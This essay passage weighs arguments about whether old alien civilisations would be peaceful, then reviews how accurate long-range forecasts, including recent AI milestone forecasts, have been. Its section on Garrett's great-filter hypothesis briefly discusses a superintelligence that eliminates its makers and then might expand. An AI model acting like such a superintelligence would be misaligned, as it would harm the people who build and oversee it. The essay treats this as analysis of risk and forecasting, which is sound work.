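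A second argument is that rapid growth uses up resources and can't last, so the civilisations that still exist probably live within their means and have little need of our planet. The premise about growth is right. A population growing by 1 per cent a year becomes 100 billion times larger in about 2,500 years, and 100 billion is roughly the number of stars in the Milky Way. Light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no civilisation could spread fast enough to sustain that growth.

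A civilisation can give up exponential growth and still take each new planet it reaches. Baum and colleagues call this type "maximally expansive" and expect it would consume Earth's resources and destroy humanity if we got in its way. William Newman and Carl Sagan suggested that truly advanced cultures would keep their populations from growing at all. *Xenology*, an essay on the writer David Brin's website, includes them among the optimists who "make excuses for extraterrestrials". Newman and Sagan may be right about most civilisations, but those that keep growing could matter more.

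### Which civilisations we would meet

Suppose that 999 civilisations each stay at one star and one spreads to a million stars. A traveller who picks an inhabited star at random will find the spreading civilisation 99.9 per cent of the time, although it is only one of the thousand. So even if a typical old civilisation is peaceful and stays at home, the one we meet may not be like that. Olson argues that advanced species might tend to be "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", but if one accidentally built a superintelligence that spread without limit, the result might be among the largest visible things in the universe.

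Robin Hanson and colleagues modelled civilisations that spread. According to Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022), a review of their paper, they call aliens loud if they spread quickly, survive for a long time and visibly alter the regions they occupy. Aliens that lack even one of these traits count as quiet.

Hanson and colleagues' evidence for loud aliens is how early humans appeared. If intelligent life requires six very unlikely steps, as Brandon Carter estimated, the chance that all six have happened by time t grows roughly as t^6. A planet that stays habitable for twice as long is therefore 2^6, or 64, times as likely to produce a civilisation. Many small stars will shine for far longer than the Sun, so most civilisations ought to appear long after ours. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by supposing that loud aliens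 will eventually fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. But if planets around small stars are mostly uninhabitable, we are not early, and our timing is not evidence for loud aliens.

The kind of civilisation we should expect also depends on how we meet it. Visitors would come from civilisations that spread. A radio search is more likely to find those that remain detectable for a long time. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, expects these to be the ones whose technology advances slowly. A message sent from Earth (METI) reaches whoever lives near the target star, including any who never travel. The argument from expansion is therefore much stronger for visits than for METI.

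A civilisation could also spread without violence. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that once civilisations have industry in space that runs itself, sending out probes takes so few resources and is so useful that at least some of them will do it. But he expects small, quiet machines that observe and preserve life and knowledge, not an empire. He is arguing against Sergey Popov, who reasoned that rational AI advisers would make expansion unattractive if its main motives were prestige and romance. Both expect AI to make decisions more rational, yet they predict opposite behaviour, because rationality doesn't determine a civilisation's goals and each of them has to assume one.

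Ivliev's argument does have one advantage. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar probes moving beyond Bracewell* (2026) points out that a single civilisation that sent out probes could have reached every star by now. If there have been 500 civilisations, each with a 99 per cent chance of staying at home, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent. This assumes they decide independently, but a shared obstacle, such as a flaw that disables every self-copying probe, could stop them all.

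### What evolution can tell us

Unrelated species often evolve similar solutions to the same problem, which biologists call convergence. Eyes, for example, evolved separately dozens of times. Someone might argue that building spacecraft requires many individuals to work together, so evolution must have made any spacefaring species cooperative.

If convergence holds on other planets, we can plausibly expect aliens to be good at working with one another, but we can't infer how they treat strangers. On Earth, chimpanzees and many kinds of ants cooperate closely with their own group and kill outsiders. Baum and colleagues write that predation is also common, because eating other organisms can be more efficient than making food from scratch.

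It is also unclear how often evolution produces technology. In a debate about SETI (Mayr and Sagan, 1996), the biologist Ernst Mayr remarked that physicists and biologists generally disagree about how often life leads to intelligence. Only one species on Earth has built a radio. Denning notes that even in our species, technology did not simply follow from intelligence. Durable tools became common only tens of thousands of years after modern humans appeared, and many peoples with the same mental abilities lived well with simple tools until outsiders forced them to change.

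Evolution becomes a still weaker guide once a civilisation can redesign its own minds, and a million years seems ample time to learn how. Ancient instincts would then survive only if their owners chose to keep them. They might, since an agent usually has a reason to preserve its present goals. Natural selection might also start again among the redesigned minds, because those that copied themselves most would become the most numerous. We can therefore learn more from evolution about aliens near our own stage of development than about the ones in claim A.

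### The comparison with colonial contact

The main rival to claim A is that advanced aliens would treat us as European colonists treated the peoples they conquered. The physicist Stephen Hawking made the comparison famous in 2010, when he likened a visit from aliens to Columbus's arrival in the Americas. Baum and colleagues quote an earlier version by the geographer Jared Diamond, who warned that aliens might kill, infect or enslave us, as humans have done to unfamiliar peoples and to apes. He called the astronomers who were preparing to transmit "naïve, even dangerous". The argument is:

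1. When people with powerful technology met people without it, the weaker side usually suffered badly.
2. Aliens who met us would have the more powerful technology.
3. So we would suffer badly.

In *The History of Contact on Earth*, Denning (2010) objects to the way people use the first premise, asking whether such episodes are real data about contact or "merely illustrations". Denning also discusses myths about the meeting of the Aztecs and the Spanish. In *Encountering extraterrestrial intelligence*, the psychologist Albert Harrison (2015) says such myths arise because many standard histories were written to flatter leaders, so they tend to leave out the conquerors' allies, the turncoats and the lucky breaks.

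Denning also regards contact with aliens as unprecedented (Denning 2013, *Impossible Predictions of the Unprecedented*). *Ten Thousand Revolutions* explains that this matters because a curve drawn through past events doesn't show what produced them ("the graph is not the mechanism"). Unless people know the mechanism, they can't tell whether the pattern will continue on Earth, let alone whether it applies to another species.

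Her point suggests a test for any analogy, which is to identify the mechanism that produced the past result and check whether it is present in the new case. Several mechanisms contributed to the fall of the Aztec capital in 1521, two years after Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred soldiers.

| What helped to defeat the Aztecs | In an exchange of radio signals | In a visit to Earth |
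| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallpox, to which they had no immunity | Absent | Doubtful, because alien germs would have evolved to infect very different bodies |
| Thousands of local allies who fought beside the Spanish | Absent as an army, though rival states might compete for what the aliens know | Possible |
| Better weapons | Of no direct use | Almost certainly present |
| A desire for gold, land and labour | Hard to satisfy from a distance | Unknown, since star travellers might get materials and labour more easily elsewhere |

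The colonial comparison is therefore poor evidence about an exchange of signals. It is better evidence about a visit, because the imbalance of force would be real, but even then we can't infer from it what the visitors would want. Harrison notes that astronomers think physical contact unlikely. Contact could still be dangerous even where the comparison fails, since aliens might harm us in ways that have no parallel in 1519.

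Others defend the careful use of analogy. The former diplomat Michael Michaud argued that until we have confirmed information about aliens, we can only compare them with ourselves or estimate probabilities from human history and behaviour. The historian of science Steven Dick opens *History* (2018), a chapter on past false alarms about alien life, with this remark. Dick grants that analogy is "far from predictive" but thinks it can give useful guidelines. Harrison reports Dick's advice to avoid comparisons so broad that they mean nothing or so specific that people expect an exact repeat.

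Their defence works best for forecasts about people, because human psychology would be the same in the new case. Around 1900, the astronomer Percival Lowell persuaded much of the public that intelligent Martians had built canals. People reacted with wonder, amusement and argument, but not panic. In 1938 Orson Welles's radio play about Martians landing in New Jersey frightened some listeners, though newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. Harrison describes a later broadcast about a fictional reactor accident, which frightened about 8 per cent of its audience and led only about 1 per cent to act. So we can be fairly confident that news of a faint signal from a distant star would not cause mass panic. We can't infer from these cases how the senders would behave.

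### Why a list of outcomes has no odds

Baum and colleagues list as many possible outcomes as they can and sort them by their effect on humans, rather than arguing for one. The beneficial outcomes include learning that aliens exist, receiving their scientific knowledge, and defeating a hostile visitor and studying its technology. In the neutral outcomes, aliens stay hidden, live too far away, or are a mild nuisance. The harmful outcomes may be intentional, such as an attack, or accidental, such as an imported disease or a runaway machine.

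Their summary chart has about 15 specific harmful outcomes, 6 neutral ones and 5 beneficial ones. Giving each the same weight would put the chance of harm at 15 in 26, or 58 per cent. But that figure depends on how finely the list divides each outcome. Splitting the single entry "Solutions to problems on Earth" into hunger, poverty and disease would lower the chance of harm to 54 per cent without any new evidence. Thorstad's objection to counting the states a machine could reach applies here too.

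Baum and colleagues say that a large number of harmful scenarios doesn't make harm likely. They leave probabilities to later work and expect that work to be difficult, because nobody has observed an alien. Physics can narrow some quantities, such as how fast a civilisation could expand, but not what it would value. Their list of scenarios may also omit the outcome that happens.

Such a list is still useful against claims that something is impossible. Baum and colleagues describe messages that act like a computer virus or persuade people to build a dangerous device. If even one of these could work, then some people are wrong to think a message could never hurt us because its senders are too far away, however unlikely it is that anyone would send one.

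### What the silence rules out

How much the lack of detections tells us about a given type of civilisation depends on d, the chance that the searches would have found it if it existed:

odds after the searches = odds before × (1 − d).

Suppose a search has a 99 per cent chance of detecting a certain kind of civilisation if one exists. Finding nothing then cuts the odds that one exists to a hundredth of what they were. If the chance of detection is only 1 per cent, the odds barely change.

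A civilisation that had taken over the Milky Way and used most of its starlight would have to get rid of the energy as heat, which infrared telescopes could detect. In that case d would be close to 1, so we can be confident that no such civilisation exists here. For a planet that leaks radio signals as faintly as Earth does, d is tiny even if the planet is fairly near. Silence is also weak evidence against small probes if, as Vidal and colleagues maintain, people have barely looked for them, because d is then small. Ivliev, however, treats the absence of probes as informative.

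The fact that nobody has taken over Earth is harder to interpret. If aliens had done so long ago, humans would probably never have evolved, so anyone who asks whether aliens take over planets will be on a planet that escaped. Observations of other galaxies don't have this problem, because we could exist and see a distant galaxy being transformed. Olson argues that civilisations spreading between galaxies may exist, but must be so rare that the nearest is almost certainly at a cosmological distance.

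### Garrett's argument that AI shortens civilisations

The astronomer Michael Garrett draws a much bolder conclusion from the silence. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI destroys nearly every technical civilisation within about 200 years. His argument has five steps:

1. Technical civilisations arise elsewhere in the Milky Way.
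2. Each develops AI, and later superintelligence, early in its technical history.
3. AI brings the civilisation down before it has settled other planets.
4. So civilisations transmit for only 100 to 200 years on average.
5. So only one or two exist in the galaxy at a time, which fits the lack of detections.

The Drake equation estimates the number of transmitting civilisations by multiplying the rate at which stars form by several fractions and by L, the average time a civilisation transmits. With optimistic values for the fractions, the result is 0.01 × L, so an L of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations, which may include our own.

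The argument depends on its first step more than it seems to. Garrett acknowledges that biologists prefer far lower values for the chances that life, intelligence and technology will arise. If the combined chance is a thousand times lower than he assumes, the galaxy would have about one civilisation even if each lasted 100,000 years. We would then not need AI to explain the silence.

Step 2 is reasonable for civilisations that already have radio and computers, though humanity is the only case we have. Step 3 is based on people making faster progress with AI than with settling space. Garrett expects the same pattern everywhere, but the order could differ on a planet with a habitable neighbour or a slower computer industry.

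Step 3 also has to hold almost without exception, because a few long-lived civilisations can greatly raise the average L. Suppose that AI ends 99 per cent of civilisations after 150 years and the other 1 per cent go on transmitting for ten million years. The average L is then about 100,000 years, and the galaxy should contain about 1,000 transmitting civilisations. Even if only one civilisation in 100,000 lasted that long, it would add 100 years to the average.

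Garrett describes two kinds of disaster, which differ in whether the machines survive. In one, AI-driven weapons escalate a war that destroys both the people and their machines, which would explain the silence. In the other, a superintelligence eliminates its makers, but a technical civilisation remains, and Garrett himself says that machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest that AI might have no urge to expand, because evolution did not shape it. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* replies that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers is unlikely to be completely uninterested in expansion. That seems right for many possible goals, though a machine could kill to protect itself and have no other goal.

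The lifetime in step 4 comes from the human timetable. In 2004, Guillermo Lemarchand used trends in population, war and democracy to suggest that technical civilisations last at least 150 to 200 years on average. Denning objected that it makes little sense to measure such a stage in Earth years when aliens may live much longer or shorter lives than we do. The same objection applies to Garrett's figure.

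The fit in step 5 is weak evidence. Garrett explains that today's radio telescopes see so little of the sky at once that they would probably miss a handful of civilisations. If so, we should expect silence whether there are two civilisations or ten, and we can't infer from it that L is below 200 years.

Garrett's later work illustrates the problem. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, explains the same silence with civilisations that "may be abundant and long-lived". In this account their technology improves so fast that they soon stop producing anything we can detect. He assumes that a civilisation is detectable while its technology improves by a factor of a million, which takes about 20 doublings:

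time detectable ≈ 20 × doubling time.

A doubling time of 100 years gives 2,000 years of detectability, and one of 5 years gives 100. With 100 to 200 years in place of L, the equation again gives one or two detectable civilisations. The factor of a million is a guess, but a factor of a trillion would only double the result. The bigger weakness is that a few long-lasting beacons or giant structures would greatly raise the average, just as a few survivors would in the 2024 argument.

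Garrett gets the same number whether civilisations die young or survive unseen, so the lack of signals isn't evidence for one over the other. His call to regulate AI may still be right, but it needs support from evidence about AI.

### How much of claim A survives

A civilisation that has had dangerous technology for a million years has probably found some way to avoid destroying itself. We have no good reason to be confident that it would also be peaceful towards weaker strangers. We also can't be confident that it would be hostile, since the colonial comparison doesn't establish its motives and a civilisation can expand quietly.

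Even a civilisation that meets the definition of peaceful might be dangerous. Baum and colleagues imagine aliens who value other civilisations and see humans as a future threat to those civilisations. Such aliens might attack humans first and regard it as defence.

Better evidence would have to show how an advanced civilisation treats those who can't resist it. If astronomers found an old civilisation that had lived beside a weaker one for thousands of years without harming it, we would learn more about claim A from that case than from any argument from survival.

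## Checking the record of long-range forecasts

Someone who can't settle an argument about advanced minds can still check how often similar forecasts have come true, and trust the argument's prediction accordingly. But there is little record of how forecasts that reach decades ahead have turned out.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence of how accurate past long-range forecasts had been. He did this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that often funds work in the hope of distant results. He found that he could learn little from old forecasting exercises, for seven reasons. Each reason suggests a question to ask about any long-range forecast.

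| Obstacle | What to ask |
| --- | --- |
| Vague wording | Would two people with opposite views agree on whether it came true? |
| Missing data | Will anyone be measuring the right thing on the due date? |
| No stated confidence | What probability did the forecaster give? |
| No baseline | Would a simple rule, such as "nothing will change", have done as well? |
| Weak incentives | Did the forecaster expect anyone to check? |
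| Unknown causes | Do we know what made the accurate forecasters accurate? |
| Doubtful relevance | Do the old questions resemble the new one? |

A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would be 380 parts per million by 2000 passes the first test. The true figure was about 370, so the forecast was slightly too high. A 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991 fails the test. Muehlhauser points out that it could have come true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

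A precisely worded forecast can still be hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but the researchers who tried to check it found figures only for other years and had to guess the number for 2000. Claim A, that a civilisation a million years older than ours would be peaceful, usually fails all of the first four tests.

### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

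The best evidence on forecasts of this length comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if at least one test explosion backed it up. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question about a slightly different list, and added 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions would break away. The last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

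Four of the people in 1988 and 11 of those in 1997 specialised in nuclear weapons, and nine of those in 1997 specialised in borders and secession. On each topic, the others were well-educated generalists.

Tetlock's team scored each forecast with the Brier score,

(f − x)²,

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gives 90 per cent to an event that happens scores 0.01, and someone who gives 90 per cent to one that doesn't scores 0.81.

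They also measured discrimination. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to commentators on the study, gives it as a score between 0 and 1. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about an event that happened is higher than a randomly chosen forecast about an event that did not, with ties counting as half. For example, if a forecaster gave 70 and 40 per cent to two events that happened, and 50, 10 and 10 per cent to three that did not, the event that happened has the higher forecast in five of the six possible pairs, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 on average.

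| 25-year forecasts | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of questions where a change happened | 12% | 23% |
| Discrimination, specialists | 0.97 | about 0.75 |
| Discrimination, generalists | 0.89 | about 0.75 |
| Brier score, specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Brier score, generalists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Brier score, always giving the true base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Brier score, always saying "no change" | 0.12 | 0.23 |

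The nuclear specialists ranked only about 3 pairs out of 100 in the wrong order, compared with 11 for the generalists. Their score was only slightly below the 0.98 they achieved over five years. They also beat a rule that used the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

The discrimination score depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. It therefore doesn't show how often confident forecasts came true. Across all three periods, events to which nuclear specialists gave a probability of more than 50 per cent happened 77 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for generalists.

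The generalists' average forecasts were better than their individual scores suggest. Among the 11 countries for which Tetlock and colleagues list average forecasts by name, both groups gave the highest probabilities to India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only three that declared themselves nuclear powers. The generalists gave each of them just over 50 per cent, with Iraq close behind at 49. The specialists gave them 71 to 75 per cent, and their next highest forecast was 52 per cent for Iran.

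Expertise made no difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that forecasting is easier where causes are regular. A country needs certain materials, engineers and a motive to build a nuclear bomb, and an expert can look for all of these. Borders change for many unrelated reasons, and few people know the politics of Sudan, Quebec and the Caucasus equally well.

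### Why slow variables are a favourable case

Tetlock's team chose both subjects because they change slowly. The team wanted topics where between 5 and 25 per cent of cases would change in 25 years. On such topics the present is a good guide to the future, and the conditions for a change may be visible decades ahead.

Someone who predicted "no change" on every nuclear question would have been right 88 per cent of the time over 25 years, but their discrimination score would have been only 0.5. The slow pace of change therefore doesn't by itself explain the specialists' score of 0.97. The specialists scored so high partly because the list also included countries such as Sweden and Brazil, which were fairly easy to tell apart from Pakistan.

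Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study. The samples were small, and they classed people as specialists from those people's own descriptions of their work. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65 per cent of their answers were zero. Tetlock's team attribute whatever long-range skill they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The nuclear result also depends on only three countries, two of which appeared in both years' lists.

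A single event could have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 11 per cent to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while the others gave 18 per cent. The specialists scored better only because no weapon was used. A record from years without disasters can't show who is best at foreseeing them.

### Turning a record into a discount

The counts in this study are detailed enough to show how to discount a forecast by the record of its kind. Suppose a forecaster says that an event is more likely than not. How much we should believe it depends on how often such forecasters say this when the event is coming, compared with when it isn't:

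odds after the forecast = odds before × (share of events that got such a forecast ÷ share of non-events that got one).

Nuclear specialists gave a probability above 50 per cent in 51 of their 75 forecasts about events that happened (68 per cent) and in 15 of their 801 forecasts about events that did not (1.9 per cent). The first rate is about 36 times the second. Generalists did so in 46 of 160 forecasts about events that happened and 37 of 1,760 about events that did not, so their first rate was about 14 times the second.

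| Chance before hearing the forecast | After a specialist's "more likely than not" | After a generalist's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80% | 60% |
| 1% | 27% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 1% |

These figures are rough, because each person gave three answers about the same country, and nobody has checked whether the ratios hold for rarer events. But the table illustrates a general pattern, that even a forecaster with an excellent record deserves much less belief when predicting something that almost never happens. A forecaster who predicts disaster equally often whether or not one is coming has a ratio of 1, so their warning shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk.

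### Why one futurist scores 7 per cent and 86 per cent

Most people who write about the distant future don't give probabilities, so graders can only count how many of their predictions came true. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the research firm Arb to do this for three science fiction writers: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for making accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and rated how hard each one was, from things everyone already knew to things no trend pointed to.

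Karnofsky checked predictions that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein had made for at least 30 years ahead. He judged that Asimov got about half right, including some that were far from obvious, and that Clarke got a similar share right, with less impressive successes. Heinlein was right about 35 per cent of the time, partly because he predicted that impossible things such as time travel would not happen. Karnofsky thought this a reasonable record for casual guesses. He had a stake in the result, since he was arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history and critics had replied that nobody can foresee such things.

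The software engineer Dan Luu judged professional futurists much more harshly. He took the names from Wikipedia's list so that he couldn't pick favourites, and graded the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent for accuracy, the business speaker Patrick Dixon at 10 per cent and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7 per cent. Several others' predictions were too vague to grade.

Kurzweil claims 86 per cent accuracy. In the version Luu quotes, 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Counting only the 115 still gives 78 per cent, so leniency about dates explains little of the gap. Most of it must come from which predictions each grader included and how much had to happen before they counted one as true.

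An invented example shows how far such rules can move a score. Suppose a futurist makes 20 predictions for a given year:

- 5 come true but were obvious
- 3 surprising ones come true on time
- 4 come true two years late
- 4 come true only for a few rich customers
- 4 never come true.

Two graders can reach very different scores without either making a factual mistake. A generous grader accepts everything except the last group, which gives 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent. A strict grader leaves out the obvious predictions and accepts the rest only if what they predicted was on time and in general use, which gives 3 out of 15, or 20 per cent.

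Different people graded the novelists and the futurists by different rules, so we can't conclude that novelists foresee the future better. A fairer test keeps the forecaster and the method the same. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the intergalactic travel calculations, had volunteers grade predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Their grades for the 2009 predictions split roughly evenly between true and false. For 2019, Armstrong divided the text into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false (*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, 2020). Kurzweil's predictions were therefore less accurate at 20 years than at 10.

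Luu attributes many of Kurzweil's failed predictions to his habit of assuming that progress would keep speeding up and rounding the evidence to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years the gain would exceed a year. Life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the rate was not increasing.

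Luu found that the accurate forecasters knew their subject in depth and learned from their mistakes, while the less accurate ones applied a few big ideas to everything. He had picked the accurate ones from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, had a perfect score, mostly from betting against other people's bold predictions.

### The early record on AI

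*The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions* (2014), by Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examines five forecasts about artificial intelligence. The oldest comes from the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. The organisers expected ten researchers to make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. They knew as much about computers as anyone at the time, but the advance took decades longer than they expected.

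The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, did better in one respect. He argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would soon stall, and they largely did. But he also belittled chess programs, and one beat him in 1967. The other cases were Kurzweil's book, the philosopher John Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for understanding, and Omohundro's paper on AI drives. Searle and Omohundro gave no dates, so nobody can score their claims in the same way. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that experts were generally overconfident, and that explicit models did better than unaided judgement.

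Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI. Many of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years after the forecast, no matter when it was made. Experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts, and like older forecasts whose dates had already passed.

One person's forecasts can also be checked. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that readers trusted Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about AI too much, given his past forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably kill everyone. A couple of years later he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also thought the rise of systems trained with huge amounts of data and computing power counted against Yudkowsky's later scenario, in which a small group makes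 a sudden breakthrough.

Yudkowsky and others objected that he was about 20 when he made the first of these forecasts and had long since disowned them. They also objected that the list left out his successes, such as taking the dangers of AI seriously long before most people did. These are fair objections to using the list to measure his accuracy, but the early forecasts still show that he could be very confident and wrong about this type of question.

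Yudkowsky did better with a later forecast. In 2021 he and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected smoother progress, discussed whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16 per cent and Christiano below 8 per cent. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. This counts only slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, because both had thought it unlikely.

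### A tournament and what came of it

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included specialists in those threats and superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have now come due, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the forecasts with the results.

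Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. They were asked how AI would score on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Specialists gave the actual results probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 per cent, and superforecasters gave them 9, 7 and 20 per cent. For the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent.

Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than both groups expected. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. So these forecasters didn't underestimate new technology across the board. The specialists were more optimistic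 than the superforecasters about both climate technology and AI, but their forecasts were less accurate on climate and more accurate on AI.

Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individually, they failed to beat the simple rules "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy greatly, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

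### Forecasts of AI milestones up to late 2026

Forecasts of AI test scores can be very accurate over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people. Their median forecast for the best result on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the actual figure was 40.7 per cent. They were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They underestimated revenue even though half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

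Longer forecasts about mathematics fared much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous problems carries a million-dollar prize. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports the panel's figure for 2030 as 20 per cent.

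AI solved two of them within about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the pattern of the prime numbers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code, and several checking programs confirmed every step.

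If the yearly chance stays constant, a 60 per cent chance over 15 years means about 6 per cent a year, and a 20 per cent chance over five years means about 4 per cent. The experts therefore gave a solution in the first year roughly a one-in-twenty chance. Events that unlikely do happen, so the early solution doesn't prove the forecasts unreasonable, but it is evidence that the experts expected progress to be slower than it was.

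People still did not expect an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the weeks before one was announced. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström 2026) calls the news a huge surprise, although OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts solving open mathematical problems only six weeks before. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that only a week earlier, forecasters had put the proof in 2035. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) says that a dinner guest asked him the night before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

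By the spring of 2026, the panel had already raised its estimate of how much AI would change society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports forecasts of the length of software task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but one model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

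Some forecasters predicted faster progress than has occurred. In April 2025, a group of researchers published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates most AI research within about two years. The same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted.

| Forecast | Predicted | Happened | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
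| Olympiad gold by 2025 (tournament, 2022) | 2.3% or 8.6% likely | July 2025 | Too slow |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 (one-year survey) | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| AI companies' revenue, end of 2025 (one-year survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Public concern, end of 2025 (one-year survey) | 2% | about 0.6% | Too high |
| Millennium Prize Problem (expert panel, 2025) | 60% likely by 2040 | 2026 | Too slow |
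| Overall pace (*AI 2027*, 2025) | Full speed | 70–90% of that | Too fast |

### Which way the errors ran

Kurzweil, the young Yudkowsky and the AI pioneers of the 1950s predicted faster progress than occurred. Since 2022, most surveyed experts and superforecasters have underestimated AI systems, especially in mathematics. They have been better at extrapolating a known test score over a short period than at predicting when a famous problem would be solved.

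The recent pattern of forecasts being too slow is easy to overstate. When a question asks in which year something will happen, a forecast that is too slow is proved wrong as soon as the event happens, but one that is too fast can't be proved wrong until its date has passed. In late 2026 we know that the panel was too slow about Millennium Prize Problems, but we don't yet know which of its forecasts for 2040 are too fast. Questions with a fixed date, such as the tournament's test-score questions, avoid this problem, and forecasters were still too slow on those. But these misses aren't independent, because the unexpectedly quick improvement of language models could have caused them all.

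*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks when individual forecasters expected artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do most human mental work. Their dates moved closer in 2023 and 2024, further away in 2025 and closer again in early 2026. Someone who had projected the first shift forward would have been wrong about the second. The record supports widening the range of dates and giving early ones more weight than most experts did in 2025, rather than simply moving every date closer.

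Readers also have to check what a survey measured. In the panel's 2026 survey, the median expert put artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Strictly, the experts were predicting when more than half of the panel would agree that it exists, which could be some time after it does. An earlier result was repeated as a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it came from a question about how panel members would later vote. If 23 per cent of a panel will choose "rapid", the chance that progress is rapid could still be much higher or lower. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the mistake, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

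### Beings of a new kind

Tetlock's nuclear specialists could study countries that had already built the bomb, and the physics was the same for every country on the list. AI forecasts have mostly been about abilities and dates, so their record provides some evidence about when a superintelligence might arrive but very little about what it would want. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the month of the Riemann proof would not have shown any skill at predicting a machine's goals.

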